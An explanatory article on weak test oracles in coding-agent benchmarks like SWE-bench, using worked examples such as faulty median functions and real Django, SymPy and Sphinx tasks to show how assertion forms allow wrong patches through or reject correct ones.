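# Weak test oracles in coding-agent benchmarks: what the form of an assertion can and cannot detect about a patch

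## What is a test oracle, and how does a benchmark use tests to grade a patch?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing a software project's files, running commands, and using the results to choose its next step. In a benchmark, the agent receives a real bug report and must produce a patch, a set of code changes that should fix the bug. Because there are hundreds of patches to grade, a program runs tests on the patched code instead of a person reading each patch. The agent gets credit if the tests pass, so the quality of the tests limits how accurate the score can be.

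### The parts of a test

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, has a function named `kernS` that used to crash on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developer who fixed the crash added one line to the project's tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives as an example of a good test:

```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The quoted text is the input. `kernS(...)` is the call, which runs the code under test. The rest of the line is the assertion, which makes the test fail if a condition is false. Here the condition is that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Without the assertion, the line would still catch the original bug, because a crash fails a test by itself, but it would also pass a `kernS` that returned zero for every input.

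A test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. In most unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program, the oracle is the assertions. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker discussed programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to work out. She described one way to test them, which is to write a second program independently, give both the same input and compare the results. The oracle problem is the general difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. When no specification or other source settles the answer, a person has to decide. Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on the oracle problem and related matters from 1978 to 2012, and still judged it much less well solved than the problem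 of generating inputs.

The survey also defines a test oracle formally, as a function *D* that takes a record *a* of what someone did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning that it may give no verdict on some records. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts is right, and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is right.

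If a program should square its input, an oracle that checks only that the output is not negative is complete, because every correct square passes. It is also unsound, because it accepts 10 as the square of 3. An oracle that requires the text `9.0` is incomplete if `9` is also acceptable, because it rejects a correct output. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, though partly correct ones are still useful.

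These definitions apply to single pieces of behaviour, while a patch produces a whole program. The `kernS` assertion may be a perfect check of how the function handles `(2*x)/(x-1)`, but it doesn't test any other input.

### Four forms of assertion

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the assertions that coding agents write into four forms. The Python examples below are from the paper.

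| Form | What the assertion requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | The result exists, is true or has a given type | `assert x is not None` |
| Property check | The result has some feature; the rest of it stays open | `assert key in mapping` |
| Relational check | A range, bound, inequality or approximate match, or a relation between the results of several runs | `assert 0 <= score <= 1` |
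| Exact-value check | The result equals one expected value or structure | `assert output == expected_output` |

Chen and colleagues also put tests that expect a particular exception among the relational checks, since such a test limits the program to failing with one type of error and fixes no single output. Relations between several runs come from an older technique called metamorphic testing. A tester who has no idea how many results a shop's search page should return can still assert that adding a filter never increases the number:

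```python
assert len(search("red shoes")) <= len(search("shoes"))
```

Chen and colleagues number the forms in the table from one to four. When one assertion joins several checks, as in `assert a > 0 and b == 1`, they classify it under the highest number present. They state that the numbers break ties and do not rank quality. An exact assertion can accept wrong output, and a looser one can catch a serious fault. `assert len(rows) == 3` is exact in form, but any three rows satisfy it, even wrong ones. A property check that a web page does not contain the user's password leaves nearly everything else on the page unchecked, but it may still catch the fault that matters most.

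### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most of the evidence on coding agents' tests is based on the benchmark SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They collected about 93,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept and merge into the code. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request on GitHub) and that edited the project's test files.

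A script then split each pull request into two patches by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in the path became the test patch. All other changes became the reference patch, often called the gold patch, which the benchmark treats as the correct fix. The repository snapshot is the project as it stood just before the pull request.

Jimenez and colleagues identified the relevant tests by running the test files on the snapshot twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the reference patch added. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are *fail-to-pass* tests, which test for the bug. Tests that passed both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which check behaviour the fix should not change. The team dropped candidate tasks that had no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped tasks whose first run suggested that the tests relied on a name the reference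 patch had introduced, because an agent would be unlikely to guess it.

Grading repeats much of this with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch:

1. The agent receives the issue text and the snapshot, and returns a patch. It does not see the tests that will grade it.
2. The grading program restores the snapshot, installs the project, and applies the test patch and then the agent's patch.
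3. It runs the test files and reads the result of each test from the log.
4. If every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passed, the task counts as resolved. A missing test counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. About 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so that test is the only check on whether the agent has fixed the reported bug. It can be very small. In the `kernS` task, the pull request added one assertion.

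The pass-to-pass tests also cover less than their number suggests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that the grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed. One agent's patch for Django, a web framework, changed how the framework encodes session data and passed all the graded files. It failed a test of the matching decoder in another file, which SWE-bench never ran.

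### Tests written to confirm one fix

The developer who wrote those tests wanted to show that one particular patch worked, and perhaps to stop the bug from coming back. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a developer's test as a check on whether the patch behaves as the developer intended on inputs close to the bug. That task doesn't require the developer to consider other patches, correct or incorrect, that someone might have written.

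Jimenez and colleagues include a fail-to-pass test in SWE-bench after checking that it fails on the broken snapshot and passes once the reference patch is applied. This check doesn't establish that the test can tell other correct patches from incorrect ones, yet the benchmark uses it to grade every patch an agent submits. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this ability by running the tests for an issue against a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones.

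A test written to confirm one fix can reject other valid fixes. In one SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether they were missing something. A reasonable programmer might make the argument work, but the hidden test, as OpenAI's post shows, requires a warning that the argument is deprecated, in wording the developers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI later found the same problem in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and said the projects' tests tend to be too strict because developers wrote them to verify one specific change.

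The problem was common in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people on each, and they flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a valid solution. That figure is probably too high, since one of the three annotators was enough to flag a task, and OpenAI called the filtering likely overzealous.

*SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the benchmark's tests, describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct, so a wrong patch may also pass. The scikit-learn task suggests that passing isn't always necessary either, because a correct patch may fail.

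### Plausible patches, false acceptance and false rejection

A patch that passes the tests used to grade it is a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues take the term from research on automated program repair and give an example from SymPy. Creating a two-dimensional point with automatic evaluation switched off raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even for whole-number coordinates. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the patch from the agent CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches remove the false error and pass SWE-bench's tests, but CodeStory's also lets SymPy accept a point whose coordinate really is imaginary.

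This is a *false acceptance*, in which a wrong patch passes. In a *false rejection*, a correct patch fails. For example, the tests would reject a correct repair of the `copy` argument if it raised no warning. In Barr and colleagues' terms, an unsound oracle produces false acceptances and an incomplete one produces false rejections.

The more familiar labels, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here because authors disagree about which outcome is "positive". *OASIs*, a paper by Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues on a tool for improving oracles, calls a fault that the oracle misses a false negative, because it treats detecting a fault as the positive result. Someone who treats a passing grade as the positive result would call the same event a false positive.

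A test suite can accept an incorrect patch because of a missing input rather than a weak assertion. *SWE-ABS* separates coverage gaps, where the tests never run the relevant code, from what it calls semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but accept a superficially correct result. In the SymPy case, no test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation was off. A simple check for the error would have exposed the patch if a test had used that input, but no form of assertion could have exposed it otherwise.

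Researchers can use mutants to look for such gaps in the tests before an agent's faulty patch passes because of them. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with a small deliberate fault, and a test that fails on it "kills" it. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a method that makes small behaviour-changing edits to the reference patch and keeps the variants that still pass every original test. In one example, from a Django task about `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, the developer's test checked only the output of `escape()`. It never ran `urlize()`, a downstream function that turns web addresses into links, so a variant that left out the change needed in `urlize()` still passed.

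### Benchmark tests and agent-written tests

The tests discussed so far are *benchmark tests*, the hidden tests that produce the grade. Agents also write tests, usually as temporary files that they run while working on a patch. Chen and colleagues distinguish these *agent-written tests* from the human-written tests already in the repository, which an agent can also run. SWE-bench does not use agent-written tests for grading, but their mistakes can still mislead the agent. A false acceptance may lead it to treat a bad patch as finished, and a false rejection can lead it to change code that was already right.

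Most of the studies that measure either kind of test used SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after its developers' review. The annotators had to rate whether the fail-to-pass tests would exclude valid solutions, but they could report tests that let wrong patches through only in a free-text remark. A task's inclusion in Verified is therefore better evidence that its tests accept valid solutions than that they reject wrong patches. OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It then abandoned SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had suggested, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

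The models are also out of date. Chen and colleagues chose theirs from the public leaderboard as it stood on 11 December 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 led it, and the agents Wang and colleagues examined are older still. Newer models may write different tests and make different mistakes, so the percentages from these studies could have changed. An assertion such as `assert key in mapping` can detect the same things regardless of which model wrote it.

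## How does the form of an assertion decide which wrong patches get through?

An assertion can reject a wrong patch only if the test makes the patch misbehave and the assertion checks the part of the result that is wrong. The function below should return the median of a list of numbers. For an even-length list, the median is the average of the two middle values, but this function returns the upper one.

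```python
def median(xs):
    if not xs:
        return None
    ys = sorted(xs)
    return ys[len(ys) // 2]
```

Given `[3, 1, 10, 2]`, it sorts the values into `[1, 2, 3, 10]` and returns 3. The right answer is 2.5.

### Four conditions for exposing a fault

Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, gave three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail. Execution must reach the fault, the fault must put the program's data into an incorrect state, and that state must eventually cause incorrect output. A test can still pass when the program fails, because its assertion may not check the incorrect output. Baral and Offutt (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, credit a fourth condition, that the test must reveal the failure, to Li and Offutt (2017), in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*.

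The faulty median can get past a test at any of the four steps:

1. *Reachability.* The test must run the faulty code. `median([])` returns early and never gets to the last line.
2. *Infection.* The faulty code must produce a wrong state. `median([3, 1, 2])` runs the last line and gets 2, which is correct, as it is for every list of odd length.
3. *Propagation.* The wrong state must affect something outside the program. Suppose a monitoring tool calls `median` and prints "high" if the result is above 100 and "normal" otherwise. It prints "normal" for 3, just as it would for 2.5.
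4. *Revealability.* The assertion must read the wrong part of the outcome and fail. `assert median([3, 1, 10, 2]) is not None` meets the first three conditions and passes anyway.

Propagation depends on which code the test calls. A test that calls `median` directly can check the 3, but a test that runs the monitoring tool can check only the word the tool prints.

Voas wanted to find the places in a program where faults hide easily. One of his examples is a statement that replaces `x` with its remainder after division by 10,000,000, in a program where `x` is almost always positive and below 100. Many wrong constants would give the same remainder and so cause no infection. Another example is a program that outputs `x*y` when `y` is nearly always zero, so a wrong `x` rarely propagates to the output. A later paper, *PIE* (Voas, 1992), describes how to estimate the probability of each of the three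 steps for a given section of code. The method needs no oracle because all three steps happen before any assertion runs.

Baral and Offutt counted how often tests fail at each step. They asked students and professional engineers to write Java tests for small programs with five known faults, put each fault into a separate copy of the program, and ran every test on every copy. Then they replaced the assertions with ones that compared the whole printed output and ran the tests again. They call a test blind if it passed with its own assertions but failed with the complete ones, because the failure was visible in the output and the original assertions missed it.

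The table counts runs of one test on one faulty copy.

| Who wrote the tests, and for what | Tests | Reached the fault | Corrupted the state | Gave wrong output | Failed the original assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, quiz scheduler | 137 | 397 | 27 | 27 | 8 |
| Students, calendar | 184 | 627 | 164 | 163 | 116 |
| Professionals, quiz scheduler | 14 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 1 |

For the students' quiz-scheduler tests, 370 of the 397 runs that reached a fault left the state correct, so a better assertion would not have helped, though different inputs might have. The original assertions missed 19 of the 27 runs with wrong output. The professionals did even worse, but they wrote only 14 tests. The testers were also humans working on small programs, so the rates are weak evidence about coding agents. The table is more useful for showing that a test can run faulty code many times without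 producing an error that its assertion could detect.

Some of the blind tests had no assertion or read an unimportant part of the output. Others read the right part but expected the wrong value. In one test, the quiz scheduler should have extended its two-week booking period to 21 March because a holiday week fell inside it. The program printed 14 March, and the test expected that date because the tester had misunderstood the rule. The fourth condition therefore depends on both what the assertion reads and what it accepts.

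### What an assertion reads and what it accepts

Let *x* be the input to a test and *P*(*x*) the outcome of running patch *P* on it. The outcome includes everything the run does, such as returning a value, raising an exception, or changing files or the caller's data. *S*(*x*) is the set of outcomes that the specification allows, which may have many members. The assertion usually checks only part of the outcome. The function *o* extracts that part, called the observation, and *A*(*x*) is the set of observations that the assertion accepts.

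The patch is right at *x* if *P*(*x*) ∈ *S*(*x*), and the test passes if *o*(*P*(*x*)) ∈ *A*(*x*). The two kinds of mistake follow directly:

- False acceptance: *P*(*x*) ∉ *S*(*x*), but *o*(*P*(*x*)) ∈ *A*(*x*).
- False rejection: *P*(*x*) ∈ *S*(*x*), but *o*(*P*(*x*)) ∉ *A*(*x*).

*S*(*x*) is an idealisation, because a bug report often leaves some behaviour unspecified. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses a similar ideal oracle, which gives the result a test should have had on a given version of the code. The paper deliberately leaves open how to determine that result, since engineers and users may disagree. It suggests that, for practical purposes, the pull request's author could decide.

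The set *o*(*S*(*x*)) consists of the observations that allowed outcomes can produce. An assertion is *fair* at *x* if it accepts all of them, that is, if *o*(*S*(*x*)) ⊆ *A*(*x*). Fairness is what Barr and colleagues call completeness, applied to a single input. A fair assertion can still accept a wrong outcome, for either of two reasons.

A wrong patch can get through when the wrong outcome and some allowed outcome look identical through *o*. Baral and Offutt give the example of a program that should store the name Anita Borg but misspells the surname as "Borgg". An assertion that the first name equals "Anita" is an exact-value check, but it still passes because it doesn't read the surname. The test has to read more of the outcome, because a stricter comparison of the first name would also pass.

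An assertion can leave a large part of a program's behaviour unchecked. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft flew a stable loop of the right shape 8.5 nautical miles from the waypoint it should have circled. A set of property checks written for this manoeuvre passed throughout, because they all checked the order of the legs and none checked the aircraft's position. Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, report a fault in the machine-learning library PyTorch that left a model's output correct but returned no gradients, the numbers used in training to adjust the model. An assertion that compared every digit of the output would have passed.

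The other reason is slack, meaning that *A*(*x*) contains observations that no allowed outcome would produce. A test of a sorting function might call `sort([5, 3, 4])` and check that the result is in ascending order. Baral and Offutt point out that this assertion accepts `[3, 3, 3]` and `[0, 0, 0]`, even though it reads the whole list. The tester can fix this without reading anything more by accepting only `[3, 4, 5]`. The strictest fair assertion for a given *o* has *A*(*x*) = *o*(*S*(*x*)), and any false acceptances that remain come from what *o* leaves out.

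The same assertion can be too loose on one input and too strict on another. Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues (2021), in *GAssert*, a tool that improves assertions automatically, start from this assertion inside a function that rounds a number `x` down to a whole number:

```java
(y == result) && (x > result)
```

Here `y` is an intermediate whole-number variable in the function. For 5.0 the function correctly returns 5, but the assertion fails because 5 is not greater than 5. For 0.33, a faulty version sets both `y` and `result` to −1 when they should be 0, and the assertion passes. The tool's improved version keeps the first condition and requires `x >= result` and `x < result + 1`. Only one whole number satisfies both inequalities, so the assertion now determines the result without including an expected value. The form of an assertion is a rough guide to how much it accepts, and one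 has to work out *A*(*x*) to be sure.

In practice, tests both accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TestPrism*, ran agent-written tests against five valid and five invalid implementations per task. The best agent's tests both failed on the original code, as they should, and judged all ten implementations correctly in only 28% of tasks.

### Faults on inputs that the test never uses

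Suppose a patch is right at *x* and wrong on some other input. Then *P*(*x*) is in *S*(*x*), so *o*(*P*(*x*)) is in *o*(*S*(*x*)). If the assertion is fair, *o*(*S*(*x*)) lies inside *A*(*x*), so the test passes. No fair assertion at *x* can catch this patch, even one that compares the whole outcome with the right answer.

An unfair assertion might reject the patch, but it would also reject any correct patch that produced the same outcome at *x*. The tests for CodeStory's SymPy patch missed its fault because none used an input that triggers it.

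In this argument, *x* is everything the test feeds to the program, which may be more than one call. Ge and colleagues describe another PyTorch fault in which the compiler first ran a function that added 6 and 3 and correctly returned 9. It then ran a function that should have multiplied the same numbers, but it reused the earlier compiled code and returned 9 again. Each call gives the right answer on its own, so a test has to make both calls in that order to expose the fault, and *x* is the whole sequence.

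Some requirements can only be checked across several calls. Baral and Offutt imagine a program that stores three strings and should return one of them at random each time. Any of the three is allowed on a single call, so a patch that always returned the first string would pass every fair test of one call. To catch it, a tester would have to call the program many times and check how often it returned each string.

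### Comparing assertions by power

It is tempting to rank assertions from weak to strong. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give a definition that shows how far such a ranking can go. Take a program *p* and a set of tests *TS*, and let *O*₁(*t*, *p*) be true when oracle *O*₁ passes the program on test *t*. Then *O*₁ has power greater than or equal to *O*₂ if

∀*t* ∈ *TS*, *O*₁(*t*, *p*) ⇒ *O*₂(*t*, *p*).

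*O*₁ is strictly more powerful than *O*₂ if *O*₂ misses a fault whenever *O*₁ does, and *O*₁ catches a fault on at least one test where *O*₂ does not. Staats and colleagues assume that neither oracle falsely rejects a program. Without that assumption, an oracle that rejected every program would count as the most powerful.

Some tests and assertions can be ranked by power with certainty. Adding an assertion to a test never reduces the test's power, and neither does reading more variables and comparing them with their correct values. If two fair assertions read the same thing, and one accepts only values that the other also accepts, the first is at least as powerful.

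Many pairs have no such order. Staats and colleagues use a program like this one, in which both 1s are the wrong constant:

```python
x, y = 0, 0
if flag:
    x = 1
else:
    y = 1
```

One oracle reads only `x` and the other reads only `y`. If the test sets `flag` to true, only the first oracle catches a fault, and if it sets `flag` to false, only the second does. Over a set containing both tests, each oracle catches something the other misses, so neither is at least as powerful as the other. Power is therefore only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of oracles unranked.

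Staats and colleagues also define a comparison that can rank any two oracles by how likely each is to catch a fault on a randomly chosen test. In this example, if both values of `flag` are equally likely, the two oracles tie because they catch faults at the same rate, even though they catch different faults. Mutation scores, which measure how many mutants a set of tests kills, can hide the same difference.

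The value of reading more also depends on the inputs. In another of their examples, a program should output on each round the number it received on the round before, starting with 0:

```python
temp = 0
while True:
    out = temp
    temp = read_input() * 2
```

The fault is the doubling. After one round `out` is still 0, which is correct, so a one-round test that checks only the output always misses the fault. If the assertion also checks `temp`, it catches the fault for any input except 0. With two rounds, the doubled number reaches the output, so checking `temp` as well adds little. If the inputs are whole numbers from −49 to 50, a random two-round test catches the fault 99% of the time by checking the output alone, and 99.99% of the time by checking both.

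There is some evidence that testers needn't check all of a program's state. Li and Offutt compared twelve strategies that differed in how much of the state they checked and how often. Checking only for runtime exceptions was ineffective, but checking part of the state revealed nearly as many failures as checking all of it. This finding applies to typical faults, and a particular fault may still affect only the part of the state that a test doesn't check.

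### Six checks on five wrong medians

The median function shows how these differences play out when several patches face the same test. Suppose that the specification asks for the correct median and also requires the function to leave the caller's list unchanged. Here are five wrong patches, with what each returns for `[3, 1, 10, 2]`:

1. It returns the lower middle value, 2.
2. It returns the mean, 4.
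3. It goes nine tenths of the way from the lower middle value to the upper one and returns 2.9.
4. It returns 2.5 for exactly this list and keeps the old bug for every other list.
5. It returns the right value, 2.5, but sorts the caller's list in place.

A test could use any of these six checks:

```python
xs = [3, 1, 10, 2]
r = median(xs)

assert r is not None
assert min(xs) <= r <= max(xs)
assert abs(r - 2.5) <= 0.6
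assert sum(v < r for v in xs) == sum(v > r for v in xs)
assert r == 2.5
assert median([-v for v in xs]) == -r
```

The fourth check requires as many elements below the result as above it. The last check uses the fact that negating every number in a list negates its median.

| Check | Old code | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not `None` | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses |
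| Between minimum and maximum | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| Within 0.6 of 2.5 | misses | misses | catches | misses | misses | misses |
| As many elements below as above | catches | catches | catches | misses | misses | misses |
| Equals 2.5 | catches | catches | catches | catches | misses | misses |
| Negating the inputs negates the result | catches | catches | misses | catches | catches | misses |

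The first five checks all test the same number, so the pattern follows from which values each one accepts. The first accepts anything except `None`. The next two accept numbers from 1 to 10 and from 1.9 to 3.1. The counting check accepts any number strictly between 2 and 3, and the exact-value check accepts only 2.5. Each set of accepted values lies inside the one before it, so on this input each check rejects every patch that the check above it rejects.

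A fail-to-pass test in a benchmark has to fail on the old code. The first three checks pass in the column for the old code, so none of them could serve as one. The check with a tolerance of 0.6 passes because the old answer of 3 is only 0.5 away from 2.5. The counting check fails on the old code, so it could serve as a fail-to-pass test, but it would still let patch 3 through.

The negation check falls outside this order because it compares two results and requires only that one be the negative of the other. The negated list, sorted, is `[-10, -3, -2, -1]`. Patch 1 fails because it returns −3 for this list instead of the required −2, and patch 3 fails because it returns −2.1 instead of the required −2.9. Patch 2 passes because it returns the mean, which is 4 for the original list and −4 for the negated one, though both answers are wrong. Patch 4 has no hard-coded answer for the negated list,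 so it falls back on the old bug and fails, returning −2 instead of the required −2.5.

The exact-value check catches the mean but misses the hard-coded answer, and the negation check does the opposite, so neither is at least as powerful as the other. A test that used both would catch the first four patches.

The relational check catches patch 4 partly because it runs the function on a second list, and the earlier argument shows that some other input was necessary. A second exact-value check, requiring −2.5 for the negated list, would also catch the patch. Unlike exact-value checks, the relation lets a tester check a thousand random lists without computing their medians, though a patch that returns the mean would pass every time.

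Patch 5 gets past all six checks because none of them compares the caller's list with what it was before the call. Three of them do use the list afterwards, but only in ways that don't depend on its order. One more assertion, placed after the call, catches it:

```python
assert xs == [3, 1, 10, 2]
```

This is also an exact-value check. It catches patch 5 because it tests something that `assert r == 2.5` does not, but it would miss the other four patches on its own.

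The counting check can also reject a correct function when repeated values sit in the middle of the list. For example, the correct median of `[1, 1, 1, 2]` is 1, which has no elements below it and one above, so the check rejects a function that returns 1. This problem doesn't arise with `[3, 1, 10, 2]`.

A tester could repair the check by requiring that at most half the elements lie below the result and at most half lie above, which is true of the median of any non-empty list. On the original input, however, the repaired check accepts every number from 2 to 3 inclusive, so it no longer catches patch 1 or even the old bug. The tester could instead keep the stricter check and use only lists without repeated values. That avoids the false rejection, but the test can't catch a patch that fails only when values repeat.

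## What do exact-value checks catch, and when do they reject a correct patch?

`assert r == 2.5` was the strictest of the checks on the median's return value. If the specification allows only one value, no fair check of that value can be stricter. The tester also doesn't have to guess how far off a wrong answer might be, as they would when writing a range, because `== 2.5` rejects both 2.9 and 4.

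An exact-value check can still accept a wrong patch if the test uses too few inputs or compares too little of the result. It can reject a correct patch if the specification allows more than one answer.

### Inputs that the test leaves out

Django has a command that opens PostgreSQL's own command-line program with the project's database settings. The SWE-bench Verified task django-10973 asks for a refactor of this command. The new code should start the program with Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. *SWE-ABS* gives a simplified version of the benchmark's test, in which `run` is a helper that returns the password the program would have received:

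```python
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 'secret'})
assert pgpassword == 'secret'
```

The reference patch converts the password to a string with `str(passwd)` before storing it. The conversion matters when the password in the settings is a number, such as `123456`, because Python raises an error if a program sets an environment variable to a number. *SWE-ABS* reports 25 patches that omitted the conversion. All 25 passed the benchmark's test, which uses the string `'secret'`, but failed a new test with a non-string password.

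It is less clear that the 25 patches are wrong. As *SWE-ABS* summarises it, the issue asks for the refactor and doesn't mention non-text passwords. The requirement comes from the reference patch, whose author may have had numeric passwords in mind or may have added `str()` out of habit. A refactor should preserve what already works, so whether the 25 patches broke anything depends on whether the old code accepted numeric passwords. The number of patches that omitted the conversion also suggests that the requirement is hard to infer from the issue. *SWE-ABS* counts these patches as incorrect, but a stricter reader of the issue could say the new test rejects correct patches.

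Another of its cases is less debatable. Sphinx, a documentation generator, turns parsed Python code back into text. In the task sphinx-8265, one agent's patch removed the parentheses from every tuple inside square brackets. That gives the right text for `A[1, 2]`, but it turns `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. The benchmark's tests covered only ordinary tuples, so the patch passed. The test that caught the error also compared text exactly, but it used `A[()]` as the input.

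The inputs also include the environment a program runs in. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, made faulty variants of the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified and looked for ones that the tests accepted. The test for django-10973 starts with no password variable set and replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that always succeeds. It accepted a variant that breaks when the variable already exists. The test for django-11239, which concerns encryption settings for the same command, tries one configuration and leaves the other settings unchecked.

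### Parts of the result that the comparison drops

Django's `Paginator` splits a long list of items into pages. The task django-9296 asks for a way to loop over a paginator and receive one `Page` object at a time. A `Page` holds its items and also has methods such as `has_next()`, which reports whether another page follows. The test, as Li and colleagues describe it, converts what it receives into a plain list before comparing. In outline, it does this:

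```python
pages = iter(Paginator([1, 2, 3], 2))
assert list(next(pages)) == [1, 2]
```

Calling `list()` on a `Page` that holds 1 and 2 gives `[1, 2]`, as does calling it on the raw list `[1, 2]`, so three faulty variants that returned raw lists passed. Code that called `has_next()` on one of those lists would crash.

The conversion has already removed the difference between right and wrong, so the test needs one more line:

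```python
assert isinstance(page, Page)
```

This is only a sanity check, but it catches all three variants. The developer had a reason to convert, though, because a `Page` does not compare equal to a list in Python, and without `list()` the assertion would have rejected the reference patch too.

The equality operator can hide differences even without a conversion. In Python, `1 == True` and `2 == 2.0` both hold, so `assert count == 1` accepts a function that returns `True` instead of a count. Whether that matters depends on what other code does with the result.

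### Results with more than one right answer

When the specification allows several results, an equality assertion accepts one of them and rejects correct patches that produce any other.

Error messages are a common case where exact-value checks reject a correct patch. Astropy, an astronomy library, has a table type for time series in which certain columns are required. When a user removed one, the error could state that the table expected 'time' as its first column but found 'time'. The task astropy-13033 is to replace this confusing message. The benchmark's test requires the new message to match the reference patch's wording character for character. A patch with the message "required column 'a' is missing" would fail, even though that wording is arguably clearer.

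*SWE-ABS* generated another test for the same function, at first with an equally rigid comparison. A language model then loosened the test to require only that the message contain "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of the two columns involved. The loosened test would still reject a message that only named the missing column, and it would accept a message with the two names swapped, which the exact comparison would have rejected.

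Sometimes the issue doesn't specify what value to return. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a study of tests that require more than the task states, gives the example of django-16667. A Django form field for dates crashed if a request supplied an enormous year, month or day. The issue requires only that the crash be fixed, but the test requires the field to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. The field already returns whatever the user submitted for other invalid dates, so a patch that did the same here would fail the test even though it fixed the crash.

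Order causes similar trouble. Suppose a function removes duplicates from a list and may return the remaining items in any order. Here are three ways to test it:

```python
assert unique([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]
assert sorted(unique([3, 1, 3])) == [1, 3]
assert set(unique([3, 1, 3])) == {1, 3}
```

The first assertion rejects a correct function that returns `[1, 3]`. The second sorts the result before comparing, so it accepts either order and still checks everything else exactly. The last compares sets, which ignore repeated items, so it would wrongly accept a function that returned `[3, 1, 3]` unchanged. Sorting here and calling `list()` in the paginator test both discard information before the comparison, but only sorting discards something the specification leaves open, which is the order.

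An unfair assertion doesn't lower scores if every agent happens to make the choice it requires. Aggarwal and Hu found a few tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests require details such as a particular order for a de-duplicated list or the exact text of an error, and nearly all the top agents passed them anyway.

Two correct patches that add the same decimal numbers in different orders can get results that differ in the last digit, because the computer rounds after each addition. Python, for example, computes `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` as 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` as 0.6. An equality check can accept at most one of these results, so testers usually allow a small tolerance instead.

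Snapshot tests, the most extreme form of exact-value check, compare a program's entire output, such as a rendered web page, with a copy that a developer saved earlier. They can catch faults that nobody thought to look for, but they also fail on any change in spacing, order or wording, even one that a correct patch was free to make. Changes to the saved files can also disrupt grading. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, had to restore the line endings in one stored test file because the altered file made even the reference patch fail. In 44 runs, agents' edits to snapshot files stopped the grading program from applying the benchmark's own tests.

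Equality isn't the only form that can be too strict. Pytest, a Python testing tool, crashed under one setting when it tried to display raw bytes as text. The reference patch for this task, pytest-7205, used a helper function that shortens long text, and set the limit at 42 characters. The issue gives no limit, and the helper's default is 240. Yet the tests that *SWE-ABS* generated included these two assertions:

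```python
assert len(content) <= 42
assert "0x" in out
```

The first assertion is a relational check and the second is a property check. Both are unfair because they require a detail of one solution that the issue doesn't specify, so each can reject a patch that fixes the crash but displays the bytes differently.

People inspected the tests that *SWE-ABS* had added to SWE-bench Verified and found tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. *SWE-ABS* calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of evidence about generated patches, points out that the figure counts tasks with a problematic test. The share of correct patches that those tests would reject could be higher or lower.

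### Unstated names and unstated behaviour

A correct patch can also fail a test whose assertions are all reasonable. Pyreverse, a tool that comes with the code checker Pylint, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. The task pylint-4551 asks it to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a value should have. The reference patch does this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the benchmark's test file begins by importing that function:

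```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
```

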